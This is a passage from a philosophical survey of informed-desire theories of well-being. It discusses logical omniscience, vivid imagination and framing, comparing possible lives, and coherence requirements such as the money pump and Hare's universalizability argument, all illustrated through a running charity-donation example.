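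One might think it simpler to let a person's degrees of belief be incoherent. But a competent person should still respect obvious entailments, for instance by being at least as confident that it is sunny as that it is sunny and windy. Elga and Rayo show that this modest demand is hard to contain. Let each sentence in a chain A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ obviously entail the next, and let *q* measure someone's confidence. If the person respects every step, then

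*q*(A₁) ≤ *q*(A₂) ≤ … ≤ *q*(Aₙ),

and so *q*(A₁) ≤ *q*(Aₙ). The person must therefore respect the entailment from the first sentence to the last, which may be the whole of a difficult proof.

Elga and Rayo avoid this result by distributing the obvious steps across the entries of the access table. A competent person needs access to an obvious entailment only when attending to the sentences involved. In their example, Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence about the weather is true. The sentence amounts to the contradiction that it is sunny, that it is windy, and that it is not both. Watson can't see this at a glance, but he works through the sentence piece by piece. Each step makes a little more logical information available to him, and he eventually turns the bet down. The same approach covers the logician Gottlob Frege, who was plainly competent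 in his own system but did not see that it entailed a contradiction until he received a consistency correction in a 1902 letter from Bertrand Russell.

The chess player fits this picture less well. Schwarz finds fragmentation more promising than impossible worlds, but points out that people can typically combine two or three of the relevant facts and act on the result, yet fail with seven or eight. Each row of an access table is a coherent view of the world. If a row includes the rules of chess and the position on the board, it also includes the forced checkmate, since no possible world has those rules and that position without the forced checkmate. To omit the checkmate, the player's row would have to leave out a rule or a piece, but she has not lost track of any rule or piece. Elga and Rayo could reply that she has not attended to sentences describing the later positions, but she need not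 be thinking in sentences.

Bjerring and Tang argue that Stalnaker's strategy fails even if one grants both of its parts, and they extend the objection to Elga and Rayo. They point out that competent people can know a rule of inference in general form, for instance that whenever "A" and "if A then B" are true, so is "B", and that this knowledge covers every sentence at once. Each fragment contains all the consequences of whatever is in it, so a fragment that contained the general rules could bring back logical omniscience. Soysal, in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, combines Stalnaker's point about words with a computational model of knowledge and belief.

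Impossible worlds, like rows 2, 4, 6 and 7 of Ben's table, cause the opposite problem, because it is hard to admit some of them without admitting all. If any set of sentences counts as a world, then in some worlds it both rains and does not rain, and a person might not even know that this contradiction is false. Bjerring wants to admit only subtly impossible worlds, whose inconsistency takes more than one step of reasoning to expose, but he proves that there are none if every world settles every sentence.

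Suppose, for example, that a world contains A, B, "if A, then if B then C" and "not C". Reaching a contradiction from these takes two steps. But the world must also contain either "if B then C" or its negation. If it contains "if B then C", then B gives C in one step, which contradicts "not C". If it contains the negation, then A and the longer conditional give "if B then C" in one step, which contradicts the negation. The same holds for longer proofs, because a complete description must include each line of the proof or its negation, so some contradiction can always be reached in one step. Allowing people a few more steps does not change the result in any important way. Worlds could instead leave some sentences unsettled, but Bjerring treats that as a separate issue. Bjerring and Schwarz add, in *Granularity problems*, that the possible-worlds framework loses most of its attractive features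 once it includes impossible worlds.

Schwarz's chess player is a problem here too. If she failed to rule out an impossible world, it should be possible to describe that world. She would have immediately rejected two candidates, a world where the bishop cannot make that move and a world where the move is no threat.

The player did have a false belief, as a defender of the reduction thesis can point out: she thought her move was safe. But she believed this because she failed to combine the facts she knew, and repeating each of them to her separately would not have corrected it. The example is therefore good evidence that ideal reasoning adds something to ideal information, even in matters of logic. It doesn't establish what a good general model of access would look like, and Schwarz doubts that a simple one exists.

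### Whether rationality requires logical omniscience

Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, argues that missing a logical consequence of one's views is always a failure of rationality, at least by ideal standards. He thinks an ideally rational person would be certain of every truth of logic, though not of every truth about the world.

Smithies supports this asymmetry with an example from David Christensen. Kelly knows that a grizzly cub is close by and that being near one is dangerous, but she fails to connect the two facts. Cherry knows that being near a cub is dangerous but doesn't know that Kelly is near one. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly. Christensen argues that removing every mistake like Kelly's would eventually produce logical omniscience, whereas Cherry could not work out where the cub is however well she reasoned.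 Smithies attributes the difference to the source of justification. Experience, which can mislead, justifies beliefs about the world, but he holds that a truth of logic itself justifies believing it.

Nobody can meet this ideal, but Smithies replies that an ideal need not be attainable. He also separates ideal standards from ordinary ones, which allow for human limits. Christensen imagines someone who has checked a proof several times and is offered a bet that wins them a nickel if the proof is correct and loses them their house if it is not. By ideal standards they should accept, since the proof is correct and a perfect reasoner would be certain of it, but by ordinary standards accepting would be foolish, because they know that they make mistakes.

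Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, denies that an ideally rational person would be logically omniscient. Such a person obeys every norm of rationality, but no norm requires calculating faster, just as none requires counting the jellybeans in every jar. Dogramaci agrees that Kelly is irrational, but says this is because she ought to be interested in whether she is in danger. He proposes, following Gilbert Harman, that people must believe a consequence of what they know only if they are interested in it, or ought to be, and it either follows by a simple step or is something they recognize as a consequence. They may believe other consequences, but most would only clutter the mind.

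The condition about interest matters because, as Dogramaci notes, simple steps can reach every consequence in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some". If rationality required every simple step, it would require omniscience after all.

Pettigrew starts from a standard argument that irrational degrees of belief commit a person to bets that together are sure to lose money. Suppose Ben is 60 percent confident that the bank opens on Saturday, but only 50 percent confident that it opens on Saturday or Sunday. He should then be willing to pay $5.90 for a bet that returns $10 if it opens on Saturday, and to sell for $5.10 a bet that returns $10 if it opens on either day. The two deals leave him 80 cents down, and he ends up losing money in every logically possible world. If the bank opens on Saturday, the two $10 payments cancel out. If it opens only on Sunday, he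 loses another $10, and if it opens on neither day, no more money changes hands.

But Ben may not have ruled out row 4 of the table, where "It opens on Saturday" is true and "It opens on Saturday or Sunday" is false. He would gain $9.20 in that row, so as far as he can tell, the loss is not certain. Pettigrew, following Hacking, holds that a choice is irrational in this way only if some alternative is better in every world the person has not yet ruled out.

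Pettigrew holds that people ought to reason further whenever the expected improvement in their later decisions is worth more than the time and effort it takes, so the view does not excuse people who are too lazy to think. A first-year student may therefore reasonably be unsure of a law that a logic teacher has derived a hundred times. A being with unlimited time, memory and computing power would lose nothing by reasoning, so it would have to be logically omniscient. It would still have to give something up to collect evidence about the world. Pettigrew thus reaches Smithies's asymmetry for unlimited beings without saying that everyone else falls short of rationality.

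### How much logic to grant an idealized person

Theorists of informed preferences already imagine someone better placed than any actual person, so they can choose how much logical reasoning to grant the imagined person. They might grant only obvious steps, any conclusion that has a finite proof, or all logical consequences of the person's views.

These options differ less than they seem to. Sobel's perfect deliberator has unlimited time. Someone who never misses an obvious step and has unlimited time and memory can complete any finite proof, and in first-order logic every consequence has a finite proof. Some stronger logics have consequences that no proof system fully captures, but few moral arguments depend on them. A theorist who wants the idealized person to draw only the obvious consequences must therefore limit that person's time or attention, and it is hard to see why an ideal deliberator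 should stop after six steps if the seventh would change what they want.

It is also hard to say which steps are obvious. Elga and Rayo credit Dogramaci with a case that is a problem for their own simple rule. A player is about to receive a card from a shuffled pack and assigns the right probabilities to the card being an ace (4/52), a heart (13/52) and the ace of hearts (1/52). The rule requires the player to assign 16/52 to the card being an ace or a heart, but many people would excuse a mistake here. Elga and Rayo expect what counts as obvious to vary with the person and the purpose of the assessment.

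Levels of competence can also be defined without relying on what seems obvious. In *The enduring scandal of deduction*, D'Agostino and Floridi (2009) construct a series of logics, each of which a computer could handle efficiently, and grade the logics by how deeply a reasoner may use "virtual information", which the reasoner does not have but supposes for the sake of argument. Someone at the lowest level could follow Ben's inference about the bank, while a proof that needed one supposition inside another would require a higher level. A theorist could choose a level from this series but would have to justify the choice, and computing efficiency is not an obvious reason for caring about someone's desires.

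Dogramaci's condition about interest suggests a more useful limit. The idealization could let a person follow any finite proof, but only to conclusions that bear on what they are deciding. Ana would then see what her views about ponds and money imply without having to believe endless trivialities. For a subjectivist, this works best if the condition covers only what a person actually cares about. If it also covers what they ought to be interested in, in the sense of what it would be good for them to think about, the theory relies on the judgments about a person's good that it was meant to explain. The limit also does not solve Baker's problem. What a person will do bears on what she is deciding, so the limit would still let her work out what she will do from enough knowledge of her brain.

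### What logic can tell Ana

Ana's views about the pond and about distance entail in a step or two that she ought to give the $5,000, so she is more like the person stuck on the crossword than the chess player. Her view about the pond comes to mind when she thinks about drowning children, and her view about her savings when she looks at her bank balance, so the friend needs only to get her to think about both cases at once. Elga and Rayo allow that a fuller version of their theory could let a person's values, as well as their beliefs, vary from one situation to another.

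When the friend does so, it is easy to run together three different claims:

- Ana's views about the pond and about distance entail that she ought to give the money. This is a fact of logic, and it would be true even if nobody held those views.
- Ana holds those views. This is a fact about her, which the friend can discover by asking.
- Ana ought to give the money. This is a moral claim.

Neither the entailment nor Ana's acceptance of her premises makes them true. A second friend, who thinks nobody has to ruin a $5,000 watch for a stranger, could point out the same entailment. Both friends could know all the relevant logic and everything about Ana's opinions and still disagree about what she ought to do.

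For the same reason, a theorist cannot improve Ana just by adding every consequence of her present beliefs. In standard logic anything follows from inconsistent claims, so she would come to believe that she ought to give the money, that she need not, and that the pond is made of glass. The theorist should instead give her knowledge of what follows from what. She would then know that her three views cannot all be true, but not which to give up. Dogramaci's rule gives a similar result. It requires people to believe certain consequences of what they know, and Ana may now doubt whether she knows that distance makes no difference.

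Real moral arguments also contain steps that are not deductive. Ana's case is unusually simple because she already believes that the pond and the charity are alike in every respect that matters. Most people form this belief only when someone asks them what the difference is and they cannot think of one. Inferring that there is no difference may be reasonable, but it is not deductively valid, since there may be one they have not thought of.

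Moving from a single case to a general principle is not deductive either. Someone who thinks Ana must wade in to save the drowning child might explain this by a duty to prevent terrible harm at moderate cost, a duty to help people one can see, or a duty that falls on whoever is the only person able to help. All three principles fit the pond case, but only the first clearly extends to giving to the charity. A logically omniscient Ana would know everything each principle entails, but she would still have to decide which one best explains her judgment about the child.

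## Vivid imagination and how facts are presented

Ana could know every fact about the charity, and everything that follows from her views, and still not want to give until a friend shows her a photograph of a child with malaria. She already knew that malaria makes children suffer, so the photograph seems to have changed only how she responds to that fact. Theorists who add imagination to the idealization think some changes of this kind are improvements.

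Sidgwick's champagne drinker shows why some theorists require vivid imagination as well as full information. He knows how he will feel tomorrow, so if having the facts were enough, his preference for drinking would count as informed even if he ignored them. R. M. Hare required even more imagination, since on his theory a person making a moral judgment must imagine being each person the action affects.

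It is less clear what vividness is. Langkau (2021), in *Two Kinds of Imaginative Vividness*, separates vivid mental images from vivid imaginative experiences, which are more complex. Clarity and detail are not enough to define either, because a blurry image can be vivid and imagining a barely lit room takes little detail. The drinker might picture tomorrow morning down to the pattern on the bathroom tiles and still not dread it. But if vividness includes the dread, a vivid awareness of a fact may just be an awareness that moves the person, and the claim that vividness changes what people want would then be trivial.

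### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Brandt gave the most detailed account of how to bring facts to bear on a desire. He based it on psychological research into treatments for unwanted fears and habits, and his definition of cognitive psychotherapy has four parts. Suppose that a dog bit Carl when he was four, and that he has avoided all dogs ever since. The treatment would go like this:

- Relevant information: Carl considers facts that could affect his aversion, such as that few dogs bite and that his sister's old spaniel has no teeth.
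- Repetition: he goes over these facts many times, because a single reminder rarely undoes a response he learned so early.
- Ideal vividness: he doesn't just recite the facts, but pictures the spaniel asleep by the fire.
- An appropriate time: he does this when the aversion is active, for instance when he is about to turn down his sister's invitation.

One process Brandt relies on is discrimination, which means attending to the differences between one thing and others like it. Carl would dwell on how little the spaniel resembles the dog that bit him. If his aversion would survive the treatment, Brandt calls it rational, meaning only that it is not irrational. This does not imply that Carl would be wrong to lack it.

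Real therapists also use praise, rewards and relaxation, all of which Brandt leaves out. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt also excludes evaluative language and the influence of anyone's prestige, because either could bring in somebody else's values. A therapist may therefore tell Carl that the spaniel has no teeth, but not that a grown man should be ashamed of running from it. Sennett doubts that Brandt is entitled to separate the factual part of these treatments from the rest. Vividness makes the separation even harder, because a vivid picture can also induce a feeling, and Brandt has to count some of those feelings as responses to the facts.

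The procedure may also count too many desires as rational. Brandt accepted that some desires, learned firmly in early childhood, would survive any amount of information and so count as rational. Sennett points out that these desires include the cravings of a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger and of an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his job and his family. Sennett suggests that it might be better to call a desire irrational if the procedure would weaken it, rational if the procedure would create or strengthen it, and neither if the procedure would have no effect. The cravings would then no longer count as rational, but neither would many harmless likings that no information would affect.

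Critics have also worried that the procedure condemns too many desires. Almost anyone who learned to love something by association, such as Christmas carols or their mother, could weaken that love by dwelling on differences. Brandt replied that a desire is irrational only to the extent that the repetition would actually diminish it. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, objects that this is no real distinction, because what "would" happen is still hypothetical. This objection seems too quick, because it can be conceivable that a treatment would cure Carl and still true that it would not, just as a glass that could conceivably bounce when dropped would in fact break.

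Piper also makes a more damaging point. On what Piper calls the democratic reading, any desire that survives the treatment is rational, whatever the reason it survives, so the alcoholic's craving counts as rational. On the elite reading, a desire survives because the person, having faced the facts, recognizes that it is rational. This reading excludes the craving, but it presupposes a standard for desires that the treatment was supposed to make unnecessary.

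### Whether any presentation is the ideal one

Even a desire that readily responds to information may respond differently when the same information comes in another form. David Velleman pressed this objection in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988). It can be set out in four steps:

1. A fact affects a person's desires only if she represents it to herself in some form, such as a sentence, a number or a picture.
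2. She can represent the same fact accurately in several forms, and these can lead her to want different things.
3. Nothing about the fact makes one of these forms the right one.
4. So the facts do not settle what she would want if informed, and "an ideally vivid way" does not pick out any one presentation.

A good deal of evidence supports the second step. Psychologists have repeatedly found framing effects, in which people choose differently when they read equivalent descriptions of the same options. For example, a surgeon can tell a patient that 90 out of 100 people survive an operation or that 10 out of 100 die. Each statement implies the other, but the patient may want the operation after hearing the first and not after hearing the second.

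Choosing the more vivid presentation doesn't help her, because she can picture her own funeral as vividly as walking out of the hospital. Giving both pictures equal attention would ignore the fact that the outcomes are not equally likely. If she should instead picture nine recoveries for every funeral, she is following a rule about proportion rather than choosing by vividness.

A defender of idealization would do better to question the third step, because some accurate forms serve understanding better than others. A patient who has read "a mortality of 0.1" and can't say whether that is more or less than one in twenty has not grasped the risk, and a diagram of 100 small figures might help her. We can judge whether she understands the risk without considering what she ends up wanting. Still, she might understand it equally well in two forms and want different things depending on which one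 she saw. There would then be no single answer to what she would want if informed.

Don Loeb drew a further distinction in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) between the effects of how a person learns something and the effects of what she learns. This matters because the case for informed preferences depends on correcting ignorance. Suppose the patient knows the risks and what the surgeon will do, and then a film of the operation puts her off without telling her anything new. Her new aversion may be wise or foolish, but she can't defend it by saying that she was ignorant before.

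Allan Gibbard went further in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), arguing that vivid awareness can distort desires. In one of his cases, a person vividly aware of what happens in other people's digestive systems would be too disgusted to eat in company. Most people already know roughly how digestion works, and it would be strange to say that they enjoy dinner with friends only because they aren't thinking about it hard enough. Unlike the craving to count grass in Arneson's example, this disgust is a response to what the person pictures, so it is harder to dismiss as a malfunction.

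Ana could have the same trouble with her savings. If she pictured in detail the month by the sea that $5,000 would buy, she might want to keep the money more than ever. A subjectivist could exclude digestion as irrelevant to why people want to eat with friends. But the holiday is plainly relevant to what Ana could do with her money, so she needs some way other than vividness to weigh it against the child.

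These cases do not show that people with strong imaginations are easily swayed by what they see. *Beyond the Obvious*, by Michel Pham, Tom Meyvis and Rongrong Zhou, considers two rival hypotheses about people who habitually form vivid mental images, that they are especially responsive to vivid information or that they depend on it less. If the results favour either hypothesis, it is the second, because these people were rarely swayed more than others by vivid information and may have been swayed less. One possible reason is that they can picture for themselves what a dull description leaves out. If so, a theorist has more reason to give the idealized person a strong imagination than striking pictures.

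### What imagination can teach

Loeb's distinction applies only when the person already knows everything in the vivid presentation, and often she does not. Someone who has never tasted pineapple can read about its acidity and sugar content and still not know what it would taste like to her. When she tastes it, or imagines it accurately from similar fruit, she learns a fact about an option open to her. In such cases, Brandt's vividness would belong to ideal information after all.

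The best support for this reply is Sobel's example about ice cream. Testers trying to find someone's favourite flavour would have the taster cleanse their palate between samples, be equally hungry for each one and try the flavours in different orders. They would make sure that no trace of toothpaste affected the first spoonful, and could run the test blind so that nobody could steer it towards a favoured answer. All these precautions help the taster find out what eating each flavour would be like.

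The example also gives a partial answer to Velleman, because it supplies a standard for choosing between presentations without assuming that any particular flavour ought to win. That standard is accuracy rather than vividness. A starving taster would experience every flavour more intensely, but that experience would be less useful to someone who normally eats ice cream after dinner. Similarly, a person who has never lived abroad might imagine life in Rome very vividly and get it quite wrong.

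Some cases of vividness don't involve learning what something is like. The champagne drinker has presumably had hangovers before and could describe them, but he doesn't use that information at the party, much like Schwarz's chess player. Picturing the next morning helps him use what he knows, so it is a piece of ideal reasoning. Vividness therefore covers at least two improvements, and a theorist who asks for "vivid information" may want either or both. It also covers effects like the diner's disgust, which are neither.

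### Whether one person can compare many lives

Some theories hold that a person's good depends on what they would choose among all the lives open to them. These theories face a problem because living a life changes a person a great deal, whereas tasting chocolate ice cream does little to change the person who tastes vanilla next. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel considered several ways an idealized person might find out what all those lives would be like.

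The person could learn about each possible life from accurate reports, but if some experiences can teach things that no description conveys, the reports will leave those things out. The person could instead live each life in turn and remember them all, but then memories of the earlier lives would affect the experience of the later ones. Sobel gives the example of an Amish person who has never known any other way of living. Someone who arrived in an Amish village with memories of a hundred other lives could not find out what life there is like for that person.

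A third method is to have the person forget each life before starting the next and recover every memory at the end. The person would then come to each life fresh, but would still have to judge them all from a single standpoint. Their judgments during the different lives might well conflict, and it is unclear which should count. Sobel also suggested that someone with so much experience might find the actual person's life so limited that they would wish that person dead.

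Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), located the difficulty in personality. People appreciate a life partly through the traits and concerns that go with it, and nobody can have all of these at once. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, condenses what Sobel and Rosati have in common into a short argument:

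1. A fully informed person must know how any event would feel to people living all the different sorts of lives.
2. To decide which way of experiencing an event is best, this person would have to compare the experiences, and so take up all the points of view at once.
3. Nobody can experience an event from one point of view and, at the same time, from another that conflicts with it.
4. So nobody could be fully informed.

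Shemmer thinks the argument succeeds against the theory as it is usually stated. The argument's weakest step is the second. Parents compare their lives with the ones they had before their children were born, and they do it from memory, without living both lives at once. A defender of the theory could say that such memory is good enough and that a rough ranking is all anyone needs. If some well-informed versions of a person would prefer to be a monk and others a banker, perhaps neither life is better for that person.

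This reply works best when the person remembering still has some sympathy with their earlier self. A former monk who has lost his faith may recall every hour of his prayers and find them empty, though they were not empty to him at the time, and recalling them in more detail will not make his memory fair. For large choices, the argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that any one standpoint is both fully informed and impartial. It is a much weaker objection to theories that require only knowledge of the options someone actually faces, and it has little bearing on Ana, who can imagine having $5,000 less without becoming a different person.

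Rosati also worried that the informed self might lack authority. Even a coherent informed self might differ so much from the actual person that she could say it was "not really her" and see no reason to care what it wanted. All that experience might also have given the informed self traits that nobody would welcome. Rosati allowed that the informed self could still have authority if its standpoint addressed the concerns that led the person to seek more information.

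### Changes that an informed self could justify

Shemmer uses a related idea to limit what Railton's adviser may recommend. Suppose a man who dislikes bitter lemonade is about to drink some, believing it is gin. His informed self presumably wants him to stop wanting the drink. But Shemmer argues that it would be unreasonable to want this desire simply to vanish, because the change would make no sense from the man's own point of view. Imagining that he has all the adviser's information doesn't help, because he would then want whatever the adviser wants for itself, including things that only someone with the adviser's experience could enjoy.

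Shemmer concludes that the informed self may want the man to adopt a desire only if it would be rational for him to adopt it on hearing the advice. That requires a justification that the man, or at least someone he could reasonably trust, could in principle understand. If the glass holds petrol, the advice easily meets this requirement, because he wants to stay alive and could check the evidence. Advice to convert to a religion does not meet it if the informed self has converted and the facts permit but do not require that conversion.

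Suppose a man has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and his informed self has tried vanilla and prefers it. Shemmer holds that tasting vanilla caused the informed self's preference but gave the actual man no reason to share it, unless vanilla serves some purpose he already has. The informed self might say that vanilla produces a delight the man has felt before and wants to feel again, but nobody could verify, even in principle, that the two feelings are the same. And because the informed self's tastes will change with further experience, they cannot permanently settle what is good for the man. The informed self can therefore only give advice based on the man's own aims and on publicly available information about how to achieve them.

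Shemmer admits that the result clashes with ordinary judgments about well-being. In one example, a man in the mood for an action film goes to the latest Bond and hates it, though he would have loved a drama. It was a good action film, so nothing he could have learned beforehand would have justified a change of plan. In another example, a man despises gay people, but his informed self has lost that contempt after two weeks on an island with a gay companion. Most readers will think the man would be better off if he lost it too. But he would conclude only that his informed self had gone mad, and his informed self would have no argument that could show him otherwise. Shemmer leaves readers to decide whether to give up the theory or these judgments.

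The condition works well as a test for the effects of presentation. The diner who was put off company by thinking about digestion could not tell her former self anything new, and could not justify the change to her. But the verdict on vanilla is hard to accept, because tasting is the clearest case of learning from experience. The obvious objection is that the man wants to enjoy his dessert, and he would enjoy vanilla. Shemmer replies that a desire theory is supposed to explain what pleasure is, so it cannot rely on pleasure here. This reply works only against theorists who want to define pleasure in terms of desire. Others can treat the wish to enjoy one's food as one desire among many.

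A weaker condition would keep most of the benefit. It would count a change of desire only if the informed self could point to something she had learned about the option, or something she already knew but had failed to take into account. She could have learned it by tasting or imagining, even if nobody else could check it. This condition would allow the changes in the vanilla and drama cases, help the champagne drinker, and still exclude the disgust at dinner.

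### A photograph beside a statistic

Suppose Ana reads in a charity's leaflet that 400 children died of malaria in one district last year, and she feels very little. Next to the number is a photograph of a six-year-old girl with the disease, lying across her mother's lap. When Ana looks at the girl, she wants to give her $5,000.

Velleman's argument does not apply here in its simple form, because the number and the photograph present different facts. The number gives the size of the problem, and the photograph shows what it looks like for one family. An informed person would want to know both. If Ana has never seen a seriously ill child, she may learn something from the photograph about what each of the 400 deaths involved, and to that extent her new desire rests on information. If she is a nurse on a children's ward, she probably learns nothing of the kind. The photograph could also mislead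 her, since whoever chose it may have picked the most distressing of several hundred.

Varying the picture is one way to tell what moved Ana. If she wants to help this girl but would not care about another child in the same condition whose photograph was blurred, she is responding to the quality of the print. If she finds that the number now matters to her as well, the photograph has helped her understand it. Under Brandt's procedure, she would then picture the other children with equal care. She could do that for three or four of them, but nobody can picture 400 children one by one, and her feelings would almost certainly not grow in proportion if she tried. For the rest, she has to rely on arithmetic and her view that each child matters equally.

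The weaker version of Shemmer's condition concerns what an Ana who had seen the photograph could say to an Ana who had seen only the number. The first could say that she had known all along that these were children like the one in the pond, but had not taken it in. Ana already thinks that distance makes no moral difference, so she could accept this as a reason. The photograph makes the distant child as present to her as the near one, which removes a difference in her feelings that, in her own view, does not matter.

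She could also remove the difference in the opposite way, by thinking of the child in the pond as one more entry in the year's drowning figures, so that she no longer felt she had to ruin her watch. Her responses to the two children would match equally well. The photograph is preferable because the second method works by ignoring what she knows about how drowning feels to the child. That is a reason to keep both children's suffering in mind when she decides, but it does not settle how much she must give up to prevent it.

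## Coherence among desires and principles

A requirement of coherence would not determine whether Ana should care more about the distant child or less about the near one. How much it would require of her depends on what a theorist means by coherence, since writers use the word for at least five demands.

| Demand | How someone can fail to meet it | Does it favour some ends over others? |
|---|---|---|
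| Consistent beliefs | Ana holds three views that cannot all be true | No |
| Transitive preferences | A coffee drinker prefers one lump of sugar to two, and two to three, but three to one | Not unless it limits how people may describe their options |
| Wanting the means to one's ends | A man wants to buy a Picasso, knows that this painting is one, and has no desire to buy it | No |
| Treating like cases alike | A teacher marks down one late essay but not another, and can name no difference that matters | Not unless it limits which differences may matter |
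| Unity, in which general desires support particular ones | Someone likes three breeds of dog, but has no general liking for dogs | Yes, it favours general ends over isolated ones |

Desires need not be consistent in the same way as beliefs. Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, describes someone who has five dollars and wants to give five dollars to each of two charities, the Red Cross and the March of Dimes. He cannot do both, but he would not be a better reasoner if he stopped caring about the charity he had to turn down.

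None of the five demands rules out a life spent counting blades of grass. A man with that aim can have consistent beliefs, rank lawns transitively and take the means to his end, such as buying a notebook to record his counts. His desires may even be more unified than most people's, since a single general desire supports all the others. But unity does favor some ends over others, because it counts against attachments that stand alone, such as a fondness for one particular football team.

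### The money pump

The coffee drinker's preferences are easy to understand. As Gustafsson (2022) explains in *Money-Pump Arguments*, she cannot taste the difference one lump of sugar makes, so when two cups differ by only one lump, she prefers the one with less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she has a sweet tooth, so she prefers three lumps to one. She knows exactly how much sugar is in each cup, so more information would not help her.

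The usual argument that such preferences are irrational is that someone could exploit a person who has them. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces it to a 1955 article by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes. Gustafsson retells their example, in which a dean has three contracts, for a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 and an assistant professor at $6,000. A candidate prefers the full professorship to the associate post, and the associate post to the assistant post, because each step up in rank costs her only $500. But she prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because it pays $1,000 more.

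She starts with the contract for the full professorship. The dean lets her exchange it for the assistant post in return for a $20 bribe. She pays another $20 to move to the associate post and a third $20 to get the full professorship back. She has paid $60 to end up where she started, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

The main reply is that she would foresee this. Suppose she knows that the dean will make these three offers and that refusing one ends the meeting. She can then reason backwards. If she held the associate contract, she would pay to return to the full professorship. Accepting the second exchange would therefore make her a full professor who had paid $60, whereas refusing it would leave her an assistant professor who had paid $20. She prefers the assistant post, so she would refuse. She therefore accepts only the first exchange, paying $20 for a post she prefers to the one she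 had.

Gustafsson answers this reply by rearranging the offers. The dean now begins by asking for $20 to let her keep the full professorship and end the meeting. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate post for nothing, then the assistant post for nothing, and if she refuses those too, she keeps the full professorship without paying. She reasons backwards again:

1. At the last offer she would take the assistant post, because she prefers it to the full professorship.
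2. At the offer before that, she would in effect be choosing between the associate and assistant posts, so she would take the associate post.
3. At the start, then, she is in effect choosing between the associate post and the full professorship less $20. She prefers the latter, so she pays.

She could have kept the full professorship for nothing by refusing every offer, and this time foresight is what leads her to pay.

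Paying may seem sensible, because she can't make her later self refuse the other posts. Gustafsson agrees that it is sensible given her preferences, but the argument is directed at those preferences, which are the reason she can't rely on herself to refuse. He also rejects the suggestion that she could resolve at the start to refuse everything and then stick to the plan. The argument assumes that a choice should depend only on the options still open, and sticking to the plan would require her to turn down a post she preferred to the one she held.

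The coffee drinker could also describe her options more finely. She could say that one lump when she might have had three is a different outcome from one lump when she might have had two. Her preferences would then no longer form a cycle. To show that she is irrational, a theorist must say that this difference is not worth caring about, which is itself a small judgment about ends.

A theorist of informed preferences has a simpler reason to exclude cycles: they leave the person with no option she wants most. Whichever contract the candidate holds, she prefers another. Reversing any one of her three preferences would remove the cycle, but the money pump argument gives no reason to reverse one rather than another.

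### Hare's debtors

Hare's *Freedom and Reason* (1963) contains a well-known moral argument that relies on treating like cases alike. One man owes money to a second, who owes money to a third, and the law allows creditors to have debtors imprisoned. Call the men Arthur, Bill and Colin. Bill is inclined to say that he ought to have Arthur imprisoned for not paying. Lemasters, in *Hare on Universalizability*, identifies four ingredients in Hare's argument against him:

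- Facts: Arthur owes Bill money, and Bill owes Colin money in the same way.
- Logic: Hare thinks that the word "ought" commits a speaker to two things. Whoever says that one person ought to do something must say the same about anyone in a relevantly similar position, and must also accept the instruction to do it.
- Inclinations: Bill very much wants to stay out of prison.
- Imagination: Bill can picture himself in Arthur's position and take Arthur's wishes as seriously as his own.

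If Bill ought to have Arthur imprisoned, then Colin ought to have Bill imprisoned, and Bill must accept the instruction "Let Colin put me into prison". He cannot sincerely accept it, so he has to withdraw the claim that he ought to have Arthur imprisoned. The argument does not depend on fear of what Colin might do. Even if Bill owed nobody anything, he could imagine being a debtor, and he would have to say now what ought to happen in that case.

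This result is limited because Bill has had to give up a moral claim but has not had to accept one. He can still have Arthur imprisoned if he stops saying that he ought to, or says that the matter is morally indifferent. He can also look for a difference between the two debts, which Hare thought was the most likely way for someone to escape the argument. For example, Arthur may have gambled his money away, while Bill lost his in a flood. Bill can rely on this difference only if he would accept it in a case where he was the gambler.

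The argument would not undermine Ana's view about her savings if she held it alone, because she believes only that she may keep the money, and a permission does not require her to do anything. She gets into difficulty because she also believes that she has an obligation in the pond case and that the charity is a relevantly similar case.

Critics disagreed about whether Hare's demand is too weak or too strong. Lemasters reports Don Locke's complaint that it amounts to little more than the triviality that cases are alike unless they are different. Alasdair MacIntyre thought that it excluded some genuine moral judgments. For example, a pacifist might think that he ought not to fight, yet refuse on moral grounds to condemn responsible people who do. Both criticisms depend on what counts as a relevant difference. If sincerely believing in pacifism counts, Hare's demand is easy for the pacifist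 to satisfy, but also for almost anybody else.

Bill could also accept the conclusion. Suppose he is so convinced that people who don't pay their debts belong in prison that he sincerely says Colin should have him imprisoned too. Hare called such a person a fanatic. Bill knows the facts, applies his principle to everyone and takes no account of his own interests. Hare thought that fanatics would be rare, and that people would find it easier to be so severe if they had never been in debt and had not really imagined it. But if Bill has fully imagined prison and still accepts the principle, Hare's 1963 argument gives him no further reason to reject it.

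Hare later tried to close this gap, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains. He treated an ideal as one more preference, with moral weight only in proportion to how many people have preferences that it would satisfy and how strong those preferences are. If Bill let his ideal override the stronger wishes of many debtors, he would be favouring his own preference because it was his, which Hare regarded as a kind of egoism. The resulting theory is a form of utilitarianism that requires people to satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, and Hare thought it followed from the logic of "ought" and "I".

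According to the encyclopedia, the argument attracted almost as much scepticism as attention. The scepticism seems justified, because Bill already applies his principle to himself and so is not making an exception in his own favour. To defeat him, Hare must also claim that an ideal counts for no more than an equally strong desire for comfort, which is a moral view the fanatic rejects. With that claim added, the requirement to treat like cases alike is no longer purely procedural.

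### Unity and convergence

Smith argues in *The Moral Problem* that good deliberation can also give people new desires, whereas Hare's argument can only take judgments away. A person looks for a more general desire that would support and explain their particular ones. If adding it would make the whole set more coherent and unified, they have reason to prefer the new set. They may also lose particular desires that do not fit. Ana might notice that she gives blood, looks in on an elderly neighbour and would go into the pond for the child. A general desire to relieve suffering would support all three and would extend to children she will never meet.

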